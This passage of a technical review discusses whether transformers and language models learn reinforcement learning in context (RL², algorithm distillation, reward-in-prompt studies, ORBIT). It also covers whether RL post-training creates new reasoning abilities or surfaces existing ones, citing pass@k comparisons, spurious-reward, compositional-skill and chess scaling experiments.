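Duan and colleagues tested the network on new bandits with random payout rates. The table gives the average number of coins collected. The Gittins index is a hand-designed method that is optimal in theory when later rewards count for less.

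| Setting | Random choice | Greedy | RL² | Gittins index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 machines, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| 10 machines, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 77.1 | 83.5 | 82.8 |
| 10 machines, 500 pulls | 249.0 | 395.0 | 432.5 | 437.8 |
| 50 machines, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 402.8 | 438.9 | 463.7 |

With only 10 pulls, the greedy method does almost as well as any other because there is little time to benefit from exploring. With 500 pulls, it falls far behind. The trained network comes close to the Gittins index except in the hardest setting, with 50 machines and 500 pulls. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins index, using supervised learning on records of its choices, and this version matched the index. So the network could represent a better in-context learning method than the one RL had found.

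Duan and colleagues also tested the network on random tasks with ten states and five actions. When it had 10 episodes to learn a task, it collected 156.2 points on average, compared with 150.2 for the best hand-designed algorithm. With 100 episodes, it collected 1,913.7, compared with 1,973.9 for the best hand-designed algorithm. They suggest that 10 episodes are too few to estimate the 140 unknown quantities in such a task, so it is better to stop exploring early, and that the network had learned to do so.

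### Networks trained to imitate learning

In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) trained a network to predict actions rather than earn reward. Their method, algorithm distillation, has three steps.

1. Run an ordinary learning algorithm on many separate tasks and save everything each agent does, from its first clumsy attempts to its last skilled ones.
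2. Train a transformer to predict each agent's next action from a stretch of its history that covers several episodes. Training minimises −Σ log P_θ(a_t | h_{t−1}, o_t), where h_{t−1} is the history so far and o_t is the current observation. This is the objective used in pretraining, with actions in place of words.
3. Freeze the weights and give the transformer a new task and an empty context, which its own actions and their results gradually fill.

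The agents in the records get better over time, so to predict their actions accurately, the transformer has to choose actions slightly better than the ones in its context. When its own attempts fill the context, doing the same should make it improve from one episode to the next.

In the "Dark Room" tests, the agent was given its own position in a 9 × 9 grid and had to find a hidden goal within 20 steps. In a harder version, it had to find a hidden key and then a hidden door, which makes 81² = 6,561 possible tasks. The transformer was trained on fewer than 2,000 of them. In a third environment, the agent had to find a hidden platform in a three-dimensional maze from images alone. The transformer improved with practice in all three environments. It matched RL² in the grid rooms and came within 13% of it in the maze. A transformer trained only on records of expert play failed to learn in most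 of the tests.

The length of the context also mattered. The transformer began to show improvement when its context could hold roughly one episode, and it needed a context of two to four episodes to learn nearly as well as possible. It learned from fewer steps than the algorithms it had copied, partly because the researchers could edit the records. If they keep only every tenth episode, the agents in the records appear to learn ten times as fast, and the transformer can copy that pace.

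### Has the network learned how to learn?

*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper* argues that the tasks are too similar to show that the model learned to do reinforcement learning in context. This forum post points out that every Dark Room task uses the same room with the goal in a different place. Once the context contains a successful episode, the agent can tell where the goal is. So it can succeed by simply returning to where it last got a reward, and wandering if it hasn't had one. This rule would also explain why the model learned so little from expert records. Every expert episode ended in a reward, so the records never showed what to do after a failure. The post's author would be more impressed if a transformer trained on the Dark Room could learn a task that involved collecting keys and unlocking boxes.

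The best reply comes from Laskin and colleagues' test on bandits. Rewards were more likely on odd-numbered arms 95% of the time in training, but on even-numbered arms 95% of the time in the test. The transformer still did nearly as well as UCB, the method it had copied, so it could not simply have memorised which arms to play. But learning a bandit mostly involves trying every arm and staying with those that give the most reward, so this success is weak evidence about tasks that require longer plans.

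Critics in forum discussions raised a more general objection, that algorithm distillation has not been shown to discover strategies nobody has demonstrated, which ordinary RL can do. Laskin and colleagues ran their source algorithms until the agents had mastered each task, so the training records already contained excellent play. Someone who watches a friend struggle with a puzzle for an hour and then solves it in five minutes has learned the solution, but has not necessarily become good at puzzles.

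One of Laskin and colleagues' experiments partly answers the objection. They filled the context with records from different stages of an agent's training, including some of nearly random play. The transformer improved on all of these until its play was close to optimal, while a transformer trained on expert records did little better than the play in its context. So a distilled learner can play better than the examples in its context. But it may still be reproducing a level of play that it saw in training, and in the main experiments it ended slightly below the agents whose records it was trained on. A stronger test would be to train the transformer only on records that end while the agents are still improving, and see whether it improves beyond that point.

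Critics also doubt that the method could work on a large scale. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of successive calculations before each action. In von Oswald and colleagues' experiments, each layer could do the equivalent of one step of gradient descent, but an RL algorithm may make millions of updates that build on one another. Defenders reply that a language model can write down intermediate conclusions and read them back, which lets it perform many more successive calculations. This is reasonable for models that reason in text, but Laskin and colleagues' transformer produced only actions.

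### Predicting the best action

Lee and colleagues introduced the decision-pretrained transformer in 2023. It is trained to predict the best action for a task, rather than to copy a learning process. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains that each training example pairs some actions and rewards from a randomly chosen task with the best action for that task. The actions and rewards can come from acting at random. Someone must know the best action for every training task, but not for the new tasks the transformer is given later.

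In the slot-machine example, an ideal transformer that sees a success on A and a failure on B would give B a 1 in 6 probability of being the better machine, because B is better in one-sixth of such cases. If it then chooses a machine at random according to these probabilities, it is doing Thompson sampling. It therefore explores, even though it was trained only to predict accurately. A method that chooses actions this way is called a posterior sampler, because it samples from probabilities that have been updated on the evidence.

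The theory assumes unlimited training data and a network flexible enough to learn from it. To see whether real networks behave as the theory predicts, Chen and colleagues tested for two properties that any posterior sampler must have. First, it must ignore the order of past results when the order carries no information, as in a bandit with fixed payout rates. Second, its probabilities must not drift in a predictable direction. After the success on A and the failure on B, for example, the player should give B a 1/3 chance of paying on its next pull. If B pays, the chance that it is the better machine rises from 1/6 to 0.3, and if it doesn't, the chance falls to 0.1. The weighted average is (1/3 × 0.3) + (2/3 × 0.1) = 1/6, the same as before the pull.

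The original network predicts only actions, so for the second test Chen and colleagues built two variants that also predict rewards. The networks consistently failed the tests on three types of bandit, even when their decisions were about as good as Thompson sampling's. So a network can learn well in context without following the ideal procedure, but then the mathematical guarantees for that procedure don't apply to it. The tests covered small transformers trained for the purpose, not language models that learn from a prompt.

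Training on prediction can therefore produce a network that learns from reward, if someone can supply good examples. Good examples are easy to get for bandits. Laskin and colleagues generated their records with UCB, a fixed formula, and Duan and colleagues used the Gittins index. For the grid rooms and the maze, however, Laskin and colleagues got their records by training thousands of agents with RL.

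### Putting attempts and scores in a prompt

Language models normally learn from text that people wrote for other purposes, so they may never have had to learn from a series of scored attempts. Early tests of this ability were discouraging. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which Monea and colleagues turned classification into a kind of bandit problem. The model guessed a label and then saw only whether the guess was right, not the correct label. It did poorly unless the prompt encouraged exploration or a separate mechanism removed the wrong guesses from the context.

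Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested language models on bandits in 2024. According to Song and colleagues, this line of work found that models did better when the prompt included the kind of statistics that bandit algorithms calculate, but still performed worse than the algorithms. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* reports that more recent studies have often found language models' exploration "brittle or inconsistent" without specific training.

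Song and colleagues got much better results on tasks that draw on a language model's knowledge. They gave the model prompts containing all the previous attempts and a numerical reward for each. In one version, they alternated between telling the model to give an answer unlike any earlier one and telling it to give the best answer it could based on the attempts with the highest rewards.

One of the tasks was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. For example, one solution for 4, 7, 8 and 8 is (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had 50 attempts at each of 100 problems. With reward in its context, it solved 90% of the problems at least once, compared with 49% when the attempts were independent. It solved 47% with Self-Refine and 44% with Reflexion, two methods in which the model comments on its own work.

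In a writing task, the model had to produce a coherent text of four paragraphs, each ending with a randomly chosen sentence. An automatic judge preferred the results to Reflexion's 59% of the time and to the best of several independent attempts 94% of the time. On the third task, ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments in text, GPT-4.1 mini eventually did about 20% better than with the other methods. The version published at the 2026 ICLR conference also reports gains on olympiad-level mathematics.

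To test whether the reward mattered, Song and colleagues set every reward to zero, and the results got worse. The results were also much worse when they gave no rewards and asked only for different answers, so variety alone doesn't explain the improvement. But in the Game of 24 and the writing task, GPT-4.1 supplied the rewards by rating its own work. The ratings may have helped it make better use of judgements it could already make, but they gave it no new information about the world. ScienceWorld is a better test of learning from consequences because its rewards came from the environment.

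### When the rewards are false

In October 2026, Kwon and colleagues tested the role of reward more directly by giving the model its earlier attempts with true, reversed, random or no rewards. A system that learns from reward should get worse when the rewards are reversed, because its best attempts then carry the lowest scores.

In the first experiment, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B made 50 attempts at each of a set of programming problems and 10 at each ScienceWorld task, with up to ten earlier attempts in its prompt. When the prompt included the true rewards for those attempts, the model did clearly better than when it made each attempt independently, as Song and colleagues had found. But it did about as well with random rewards or none. Reversing the rewards made its results on the programming problems only slightly worse, and they were still well above the results from independent attempts.

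In this experiment, different rewards could lead to different later attempts, which would change the prompt. To rule this out, Kwon and colleagues collected five attempts at each programming problem and kept them fixed while varying only the rewards. They tested six models on 30 problems from each of two collections, for a total of 360 problem-model pairs. In 213 pairs, seeing the attempts with true rewards brought no improvement over independent attempts. In 133, it helped, but random or reversed rewards helped at least as much. True rewards gave the best result in only 14 pairs.

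The figure of 14 out of 360 slightly understates how much the rewards mattered, because most of the pairs showed no improvement. Among the 147 that did improve, the model did better with true rewards than with random ones in about 10%. Ties also counted against the rewards, so the other 133 include problems on which a model did equally well with both. Even so, the rewards made little difference in most of the cases where the model improved.

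Kwon and colleagues then measured how often the model repeated its earlier attempts. With no earlier attempts in the prompt, 16.3% of Qwen3.5-9B's new programs had the same structure as one of a set of ten earlier programs. Putting those ten in the prompt without rewards raised the figure to 34.3%. Adding true rewards reduced copies of the worst attempt from 3.1% to 2.5% of new programs and increased copies of the best from 1.8% to 3.0%. But moving the best attempt to the end of the prompt had a much larger effect, raising its share to 13.2%.

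Failure did little to make the model explore. When the prompt gave every attempt a reward of zero, about 27% of new programs still copied earlier ones. Telling the model to try something different left the figure at about 30%, almost the same as with true rewards. By contrast, a policy-gradient algorithm would make the model less likely to repeat a failed attempt.

Shuffling lines in the middle of the earlier programs hardly changed the average score, but replacing the programs with attempts at another problem halved it. The shuffling result resembles Min and colleagues' finding that random labels do little harm to in-context learning. Kwon and colleagues conclude that putting raw attempts and rewards in a prompt is a form of in-context learning rather than RL without weight changes.

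### How to reconcile the two sets of results

Song and colleagues found that removing the reward hurt performance, while Kwon and colleagues found that it hardly mattered. Among other differences in method, Song and colleagues replaced the rewards with zeros, so the model saw every attempt scored as a failure, while Kwon and colleagues left the rewards out entirely. Differences in the instructions probably don't explain the conflicting results, because Kwon and colleagues saw the same pattern when they told the model to explore, to exploit its best attempts or to reason about the rewards.

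The difference in models may matter more. Kwon and colleagues used small and mid-sized models, such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and note that they did not test very large ones. In Jerry Wei and colleagues' experiments, small models also tended to ignore reversed labels, while large ones followed them. The same could be true of rewards, and repeating the test with reversed rewards on a frontier model would check this directly.

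Kwon and colleagues' result also applies only to raw records of attempts. When they replaced the records with written summaries of what had gone wrong, the share of copied programs fell to about 12%, lower than when the prompt contained no attempts. Summaries may therefore help a model avoid repeating itself, although less copying doesn't necessarily mean better answers. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill's successful experiment with Gemini 3 Pro also gave the model more information, including a description of each task written as code.

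*TR-ICRL* (Jiang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) combined rewards with written feedback, without access to the right answers. The method finds questions similar to the target question and has the model attempt each one eight times. It treats the most common answer to each as correct, tells the model whether each attempt matched it, and asks the model to comment on its reasoning. The model then answers the target question several times and gives the most common answer. This raised the score of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 7.9% to about 18.8%.

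The written comments and the final vote may account for much of the improvement, so the effect of reward alone is unclear. Some of the other results resemble Kwon and colleagues'. Questions from an unrelated subject helped less, and the method worked best when the most similar questions came last in the prompt. Performance began to decline as more experience filled the context, and after six rounds Qwen3-8B did worse on one set of mathematics problems than it had at the start.

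### Using RL to teach a language model to explore

Developers can also train a language model to learn from its earlier attempts. "Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL" applies the idea behind RL² to language models with a method called ORBIT. The researchers trained Qwen3 models on five games: Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle, blackjack, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with predictable habits. The model played each game three times in a row with the earlier rounds still in its context, and its reward was the number of rounds it completed successfully. Losing a round while gathering information could therefore increase its total reward if the information helped it win the next two.

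The training used GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1, and took only 100 updates. The researchers then froze the weights and tested the model on two new games: a maze in which it could see only its immediate surroundings, and Mastermind, in which it had to deduce a hidden sequence from feedback on its guesses. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same five games with ordinary RL, which rewarded each round separately. The table gives third-try success rates for the version with 8 billion weights.

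| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 22% | 27% |
| Ordinary RL, one round at a time | 45% | 21% |
| ORBIT, reward over three rounds | 55% | 59% |

The most informative comparison is between ORBIT and ordinary RL. Both used the same games, but only ORBIT rewarded the model for learning something in one round that would help it in the next. The ORBIT model's success rate rose with each round, while the ordinary RL model's soon levelled off or fell. A larger ORBIT model, with 14 billion weights, matched GPT-5.2, then one of OpenAI's strongest models. Increasing the model's size helped most in the third round and made little difference in the first, as one would expect if larger models were better at using what they had learned.

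ORBIT also made the model explore more. After failing its first round in the maze, the ORBIT model visited an average of 4.69 new positions in the second, compared with 1.64 for the untrained model. But ordinary RL raised the average to 4.11, so rewarding all three rounds together may have helped mainly by teaching the model to use what it discovered. In one maze, it noted that two earlier routes had failed, took a different turn, and reached the goal.

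The experiment used only two test games, and Mastermind is similar to Wordle, where the player also deduces a hidden sequence from feedback. The researchers limited each game to three rounds because the models could take in only about 32,000 tokens. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model could keep improving over hundreds of attempts, as RL agents do.

Within those limits, the ORBIT model learned an unfamiliar game by trial and error without any change to its weights, which is what advocates of in-context learning hope for. But much of this ability came from RL. To get the same result without RL, a developer would need records of good exploration for the model to imitate. A formula can generate these records for slot machines, but no such formula exists for most tasks people would want an AI system to learn.

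## Does reinforcement learning create new abilities or bring out existing ones?

RL might only make a model more likely to give good answers that it already gave occasionally. A developer could then get much the same result by asking the base model many times and checking the answers, so RL would be a convenience. But if RL leads to answers that the base model would practically never give, it is closer to a requirement. Since early 2025, researchers have argued about this mostly by comparing how many attempts models need to solve a problem before and after RL.

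### One attempt or hundreds

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k independent attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. For that problem,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score on a test is the average over its problems. Suppose a test has just two problems.

| | Base model | After RL |
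|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem 1 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Chance of solving problem 2 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Average with one attempt (pass@1) | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| Average with 256 attempts (pass@256) | 0.96 | 0.50 |

With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained model scores 15 times as high as the base model. The base model takes the lead at 28 attempts. With 256, it almost certainly solves the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, while the RL-trained model can never score above 50%.

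The RL-trained model is the better choice for someone who wants one reliable answer. A high pass@256 helps in practice only if someone can pick out the right answer from 256 attempts, but it gives a better idea of the range of problems a model can solve at all.

### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for mathematics, programming and questions about images in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The RL-trained versions solved more problems when the models had few attempts at each, but the base models caught up at tens or hundreds of attempts and usually overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained counterpart when each had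 128 attempts.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and tracked its performance during training. The table shows the percentage of problems it solved on two sets that it was not trained on.

| Model | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
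| After 150 updates | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| After 300 updates | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| After 450 updates | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

On Omni-MATH, the harder set, the model's success rate with one attempt nearly tripled, but the range of problems it could solve shrank. On MATH500, after the first 150 updates, the RL-trained model was slightly ahead of the base model even at 256 attempts. But the base model can solve nearly all of MATH500 given enough attempts, so RL has little room to improve on it.

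RL-trained models mostly solved problems that their starting models could also solve. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 math competition, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. The RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a set of about 50 programming problems, another RL-trained model solved 20, and its starting model solved 19 of those.

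Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success. Answers in the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have about a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the successful solutions to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 hardest problems it got right. On AIME 2024, it had one for five of six such problems. The programming results followed the same pattern, even though guessing is very unlikely to produce a program that passes every test.

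The claim that RL-trained models use only reasoning already present in the base model needs more than this. Yue and colleagues tested it with perplexity, which measures how surprising a model finds a text of T tokens:

PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}))

Here x is the problem and y_t is the t-th token of the answer. The RL-trained model's answers had no higher perplexity under the base model than the base model's own typical answers. However, the test used only two problems, and averaging over tokens can hide one unlikely token that the answer depends on. Suppose the base model would choose that token once in 10,000 attempts. In a 1,000-token answer, it multiplies the perplexity by 10,000^(1/1000), an increase of less than 1%, so the answer would look ordinary even though the base model would almost never produce it.

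The RL runs were also small by current standards. The one in the table used about 460,000 answers, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero and more than 100 million for Beam. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more RL would take a model beyond its base model's abilities. They think current methods struggle to do this because a model explores by sampling its own answers. Answers unlike its usual ones are usually nonsense and get no reward, so training keeps reinforcing answers that pretraining already made likely.

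### When the rewards are random

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B became much better at mathematics after training with random rewards, which contain no information about the right answers. Models from other families, such as Llama, mostly did not improve.

A random reward is as likely to favour a wrong answer as a right one, so it can't teach a model which answers are right. The improvement must come from a side effect of training. Shao and colleagues pointed to clipping, which limits how far each GRPO update can go and can favour behaviour the model already tends to produce. Qwen2.5-Math often works through problems by writing code, which happened to work well, and training made it do this more often.

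So a higher score after RL is not enough to show that the model learned anything from the reward. Researchers also need to train a second copy with random rewards and test more than one family of models. This matters for Yue and colleagues' results because they relied mainly on Qwen2.5, and RL can bring out the most in a model with so much unused ability. But the random-reward result doesn't rule out that accurate rewards can do more than random ones.

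### A few choices in each answer

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) measured how much of an answer RL changes. On 120 AIME problems, RL raised the base model Qwen3-4B-Base's success rate with one attempt from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then used the base and RL-trained models together to write answers one token at a time. If both models had the same most likely next token, the base model sampled the token as usual, and if not, the RL-trained model's most likely token was used.

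The RL-trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, yet the joint answers were right 18.4% of the time, enough to achieve about nine-tenths of the gain from RL. Every joint answer began with "Alright", the RL-trained model's usual opening. When Zhang and colleagues made the base model start with this word and gave it no other help, it scored 13.2%, enough to achieve about a third of the gain.

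The rest was harder to get without the RL-trained model. Always using the base model's most likely token at the points of disagreement gave only 14.7%. The RL-trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but inserting such words by fixed rules didn't reproduce the benefit either. The benefit depended on which token the RL-trained model chose at each point. An average joint answer had about 6,200 tokens, so 4% is roughly 250 choices, and each one affects everything the base model writes after it.

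With 256 attempts, the joint method solved 67.5% of the problems, while the RL-trained model alone solved 61.4%. Letting the base model write most of the text preserved some of the variety that RL removes. Zhang and colleagues' results therefore partly support both sides, because the base model could already write nearly all of a good answer but did not reliably make the choices that led to one.

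### Problems that the base model almost never solves

If a base model solves most of a benchmark given enough attempts, the benchmark can't show whether RL adds anything new. Yuan, Chen and colleagues call this the "reranking illusion" in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025). A fairer test uses problems that the base model fails even after many attempts.

*ProRL* (2025), a study of unusually long RL training, reported progress on such problems. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), ProRL's evidence came from puzzles with letters arranged in two dimensions, on which the base model did poorly. But ProRL trained its model on a large mixture of tasks, which makes it hard to tell how the model acquired a new strategy.

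Sun and colleagues wanted a test that could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data, so they invented a programming language and wrote new puzzles for Manufactoria, an old computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept exactly those tapes that contain a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each.

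Ordinary RL failed because every attempt got a reward of zero. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. The model improved at first but stalled after about 100 updates, with almost no complete solutions. They then went back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more updates the model succeeded less than 1% of the time, and then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

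The experiment shows that RL can take a model from no observed successes to mastery when the reward gives partial credit. The partial credit was essential, so the result is not evidence that a pass-or-fail reward can produce an ability from nothing. In related tests on programs that simulate bouncing balls, RL-trained models handled harder versions of familiar problems and some combinations of them, but mostly failed when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

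In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) designed a task where they could check every step. They pretrained a small transformer on rules for rewriting strings of letters. One rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", so the model can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". They then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the correct letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time exceeds this limit.

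The pretrained model solved only 17.5% of 80 test problems, and none of the 32 hardest, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. After RL, the model could solve hard problems within 16 attempts. It had learned shortcuts that never appeared in its pretraining data, such as turning "bae" directly into "a". The shortcuts became common only after thousands of updates, and the model reused them on new problems.

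For comparison, the researchers tried rejection fine-tuning, which uses the same rewards as RL but trains the model to reproduce only its successful answers. It improved the model faster at first and then levelled off, because it copied faulty steps that occurred in successful answers. GRPO also uses the failures. If 4 of 16 answers succeed, each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. A faulty step that occurs in 2 successes and 9 failures then has a total of 2 × 1.73 − 9 × 0.58, or about −1.7, so it becomes less likely. Rejection fine-tuning would reinforce the same step because it trains only on successes.

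Abdulsalam and colleagues found the same main result with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logical circuits. In the string task, though, the hardest problems were hard because of the length limit. The pretrained model had learned every rule it needed but lacked a short way to apply them. RL taught it a shorter way, but only when pretraining had given it enough practice at chaining reductions.

### Combining known skills

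RL may create new abilities by combining old ones, as shortcuts made from familiar steps suggest. Yuan and colleagues tested this with 25 functions that change a string of letters, each with a meaningless name such as func_16. If func_2 reversed a string and func_16 doubled each letter, then func_2(func_16("ab")) would be "bbaa". They first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each function does, choosing a Llama model partly because of the odd results with Qwen.

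Next they used RL to train the model on combinations of two functions, rewarding only correct outputs. They then tested it on functions it had learned individually but never practised combining. Its accuracy on combinations of three rose from 5% to about 30%, and on combinations of four from 1% to 15%. RL on single functions had almost no effect on longer combinations. Rejection fine-tuning on the same two-function problems reached 15% on new pairs, compared with 64% for RL. On combinations of three, it never exceeded 2.6%.

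Yuan and colleagues found that the ability to combine functions also carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, but only in a model that already had the basic Countdown skills.

Other experiments have had mixed results. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with RL on separate mathematical skills became good at each one, often with more than 69% accuracy, but usually failed when a problem needed two at once. Their accuracy stayed near zero on problems that required a new kind of strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly finds that training on separate skills may not be enough for tasks that combine them, although training on combined tasks helps with the separate skills.

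These results fit Yuan and colleagues' finding that the training must include combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) fits it too. Researchers joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the answer to one became part of the next. A model with 4 billion weights reached 69% accuracy on chains of three problems after RL on these pairs, compared with 40% after RL on ordinary problems. A model with 30 billion weights reached 78%, compared with 58%.

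*Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with Yuan and colleagues' results. Its experiments used chains of arithmetic problems. When supervised fine-tuning included some two-part chains, RL extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part separately. A likely reason is that this RL started with chains of three to five parts, while Yuan and colleagues started with two. RL needs some successes to reinforce, and a model that has never combined parts will sometimes get a two-part chain right by chance, but seldom a five-part one.

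RL can also teach some skills better than others, and a single score hides the difference. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) classified Countdown solutions by their structure. An expression such as (a + b) × (c − d) is balanced because it splits into two equal parts, while a − (b × (c + d)) nests one operation inside another on the right. RL-trained models handled problems with more numbers than they had trained on, and produced structures they had not seen in training. They mastered balanced expressions first and remained unreliable on those nested to the right.

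### Following chess models from pretraining to RL

Most of these studies start from an existing pretrained model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) also varies the pretraining, which would cost far too much with large language models. It uses chess, where a program can check every move and the researchers know exactly what data the model was trained on.

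They pretrained transformers of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion weights, to predict the next token in records of human games. Each move takes four tokens, for the piece, the square it leaves, the square it reaches, and any special feature such as check. Supervised fine-tuning then taught the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move, so the models reasoned step by step, as language models do, but in moves instead of words. Finally, they trained the models with RL on puzzles with one best move at each turn. The reward was 1 if every move was right and 0 otherwise.

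The main experiment covered 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, using models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million weights. RL improved success with one attempt throughout, and the results fitted a single formula:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the share of puzzles solved with one attempt, and C is the amount of computation spent on RL. L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts human games it has not seen. f(L) is the success rate at a reference amount of RL, C_ref, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL. This gain depends on the number of weights N and, more strongly, on the number of pretraining tokens T. For example, if f(L) is 0.30 and g is 0.04, a model with a tenth of the reference amount of RL should solve 26% of the puzzles.

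Pretraining therefore helped in two ways. Models that predicted human games better also performed better after the same amount of RL, and at the largest amounts of RL, their final ranking matched their pretraining ranking almost perfectly. Models pretrained on more games also gained more from each further increase in RL. Shen and colleagues found the same two patterns when they trained a language model with 1 billion weights on mathematical text.

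For runs left out of the fit, the formula's predictions were within about 2 percentage points of the actual results. When the researchers left out all the runs of the largest model, the typical error for those runs rose to about 5 points, so the formula may not be reliable for models much larger than the ones they trained.

### What RL did to individual moves

In chess, we can measure how likely a model was to choose each legal move before and after RL. If RL only sharpened the model's preferences, the new probabilities would be the old ones raised to some power greater than 1 and rescaled to add up to 1. The most likely move would become more likely, but the moves would stay in the same order. With a power of 2, for instance, three moves with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would end up at about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

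Shen and colleagues examined a model with 50 million weights and found that RL sharpened its preferences on average. But by one measure, sharpening accounted for only about 17% of the change after 750 updates. The rest varied from position to position. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On harder ones, it more often brought in a correct move from outside the top three that started below 5% probability, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move the model already preferred.

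The last two effects both occurred in one of the hardest puzzles. The pretrained model gave about 95% of its probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one, b6 to e3. Fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves. During RL, the right move became the most likely, but a different wrong move kept a substantial share of the probability.

Shen and colleagues call the surfaced moves "nearly absent", which is a little strong for anything below 5%. A model that gives a move a probability of 4% will choose it at least once in 16 attempts about half the time. But a puzzle may need several such moves in a row, and if it needs four with a 4% chance each, the model will solve it about once in 390,000 attempts. If RL makes each of these moves likely, the model can routinely reach a solution that it almost never reached before.

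RL clearly increased the number of puzzles the 20-million-weight model solved within 16 attempts (pass@16). For the larger models, pass@16 stayed almost flat and sometimes fell slightly, which agrees with Yue and colleagues. The analysis of moves suggests that RL brought some puzzles within reach but made the model favor wrong moves more strongly on others, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. Pass@16 can therefore stay flat even when RL lets a model solve new puzzles. Because the total barely changed, a developer who wants a model to solve a wider range of puzzles may do better to spend more on pretraining.

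### Why the best share for RL grows with the budget

Shen and colleagues also looked for the best share of a fixed computation budget to give to RL. For the 20-million-weight model, the share that gave the best single-attempt results rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a tenfold increase in pretraining adds a percentage points to the final score, and a tenfold increase in RL adds b. Spending P on pretraining and C on RL gives a score of a log₁₀ P + b log₁₀ C, plus a constant. With P + C fixed, the best split is the one where moving a little computation from one to the other makes no difference. That requires a/P = b/C, so the best share for RL is

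C / (P + C) = b / (a + b)

If a is 19 and b is 1, RL should get 5% of the computation. If a falls to 2, RL should get a third. For a model of fixed size, a falls because extra games make the model much better at predicting moves early in pretraining, but help less and less later. Meanwhile, b rises because RL improves a model faster if it was pretrained on more games. With a small budget, then, RL starts too soon if it takes computation from pretraining. With a large budget, pretraining has already produced most of the improvement it can for a model of that size.

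The trend is gentler when model size grows with the budget. Using their formula, Shen and colleagues estimate that the best share rises from about 20% for the model with 50 million weights to 28% for the one with 680 million. They also found that a moderately different split would perform almost as well.

This may partly explain the growth of RL at companies such as Reflection AI, which used more chip time on RL than on pretraining for its Beam model. But a company can't use the chess figures to choose its own split, because they count arithmetic operations instead of chip time and come from tiny models solving puzzles with exact answers. The figures are also based on success in one attempt, and the best split for pass@16 would often put more compute into pretraining.

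### When the chance is one in a billion

A language model gives every possible token some probability above zero, so a base model could in principle produce any text, including a correct proof that nobody has found yet. In this sense, the base model could have produced every answer, so the fact that it could have produced a particular one can't count against RL. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even choosing tokens at random would eventually succeed given an astronomically large number of attempts, and they base their case on what base models do within 128 or 1,024 attempts.

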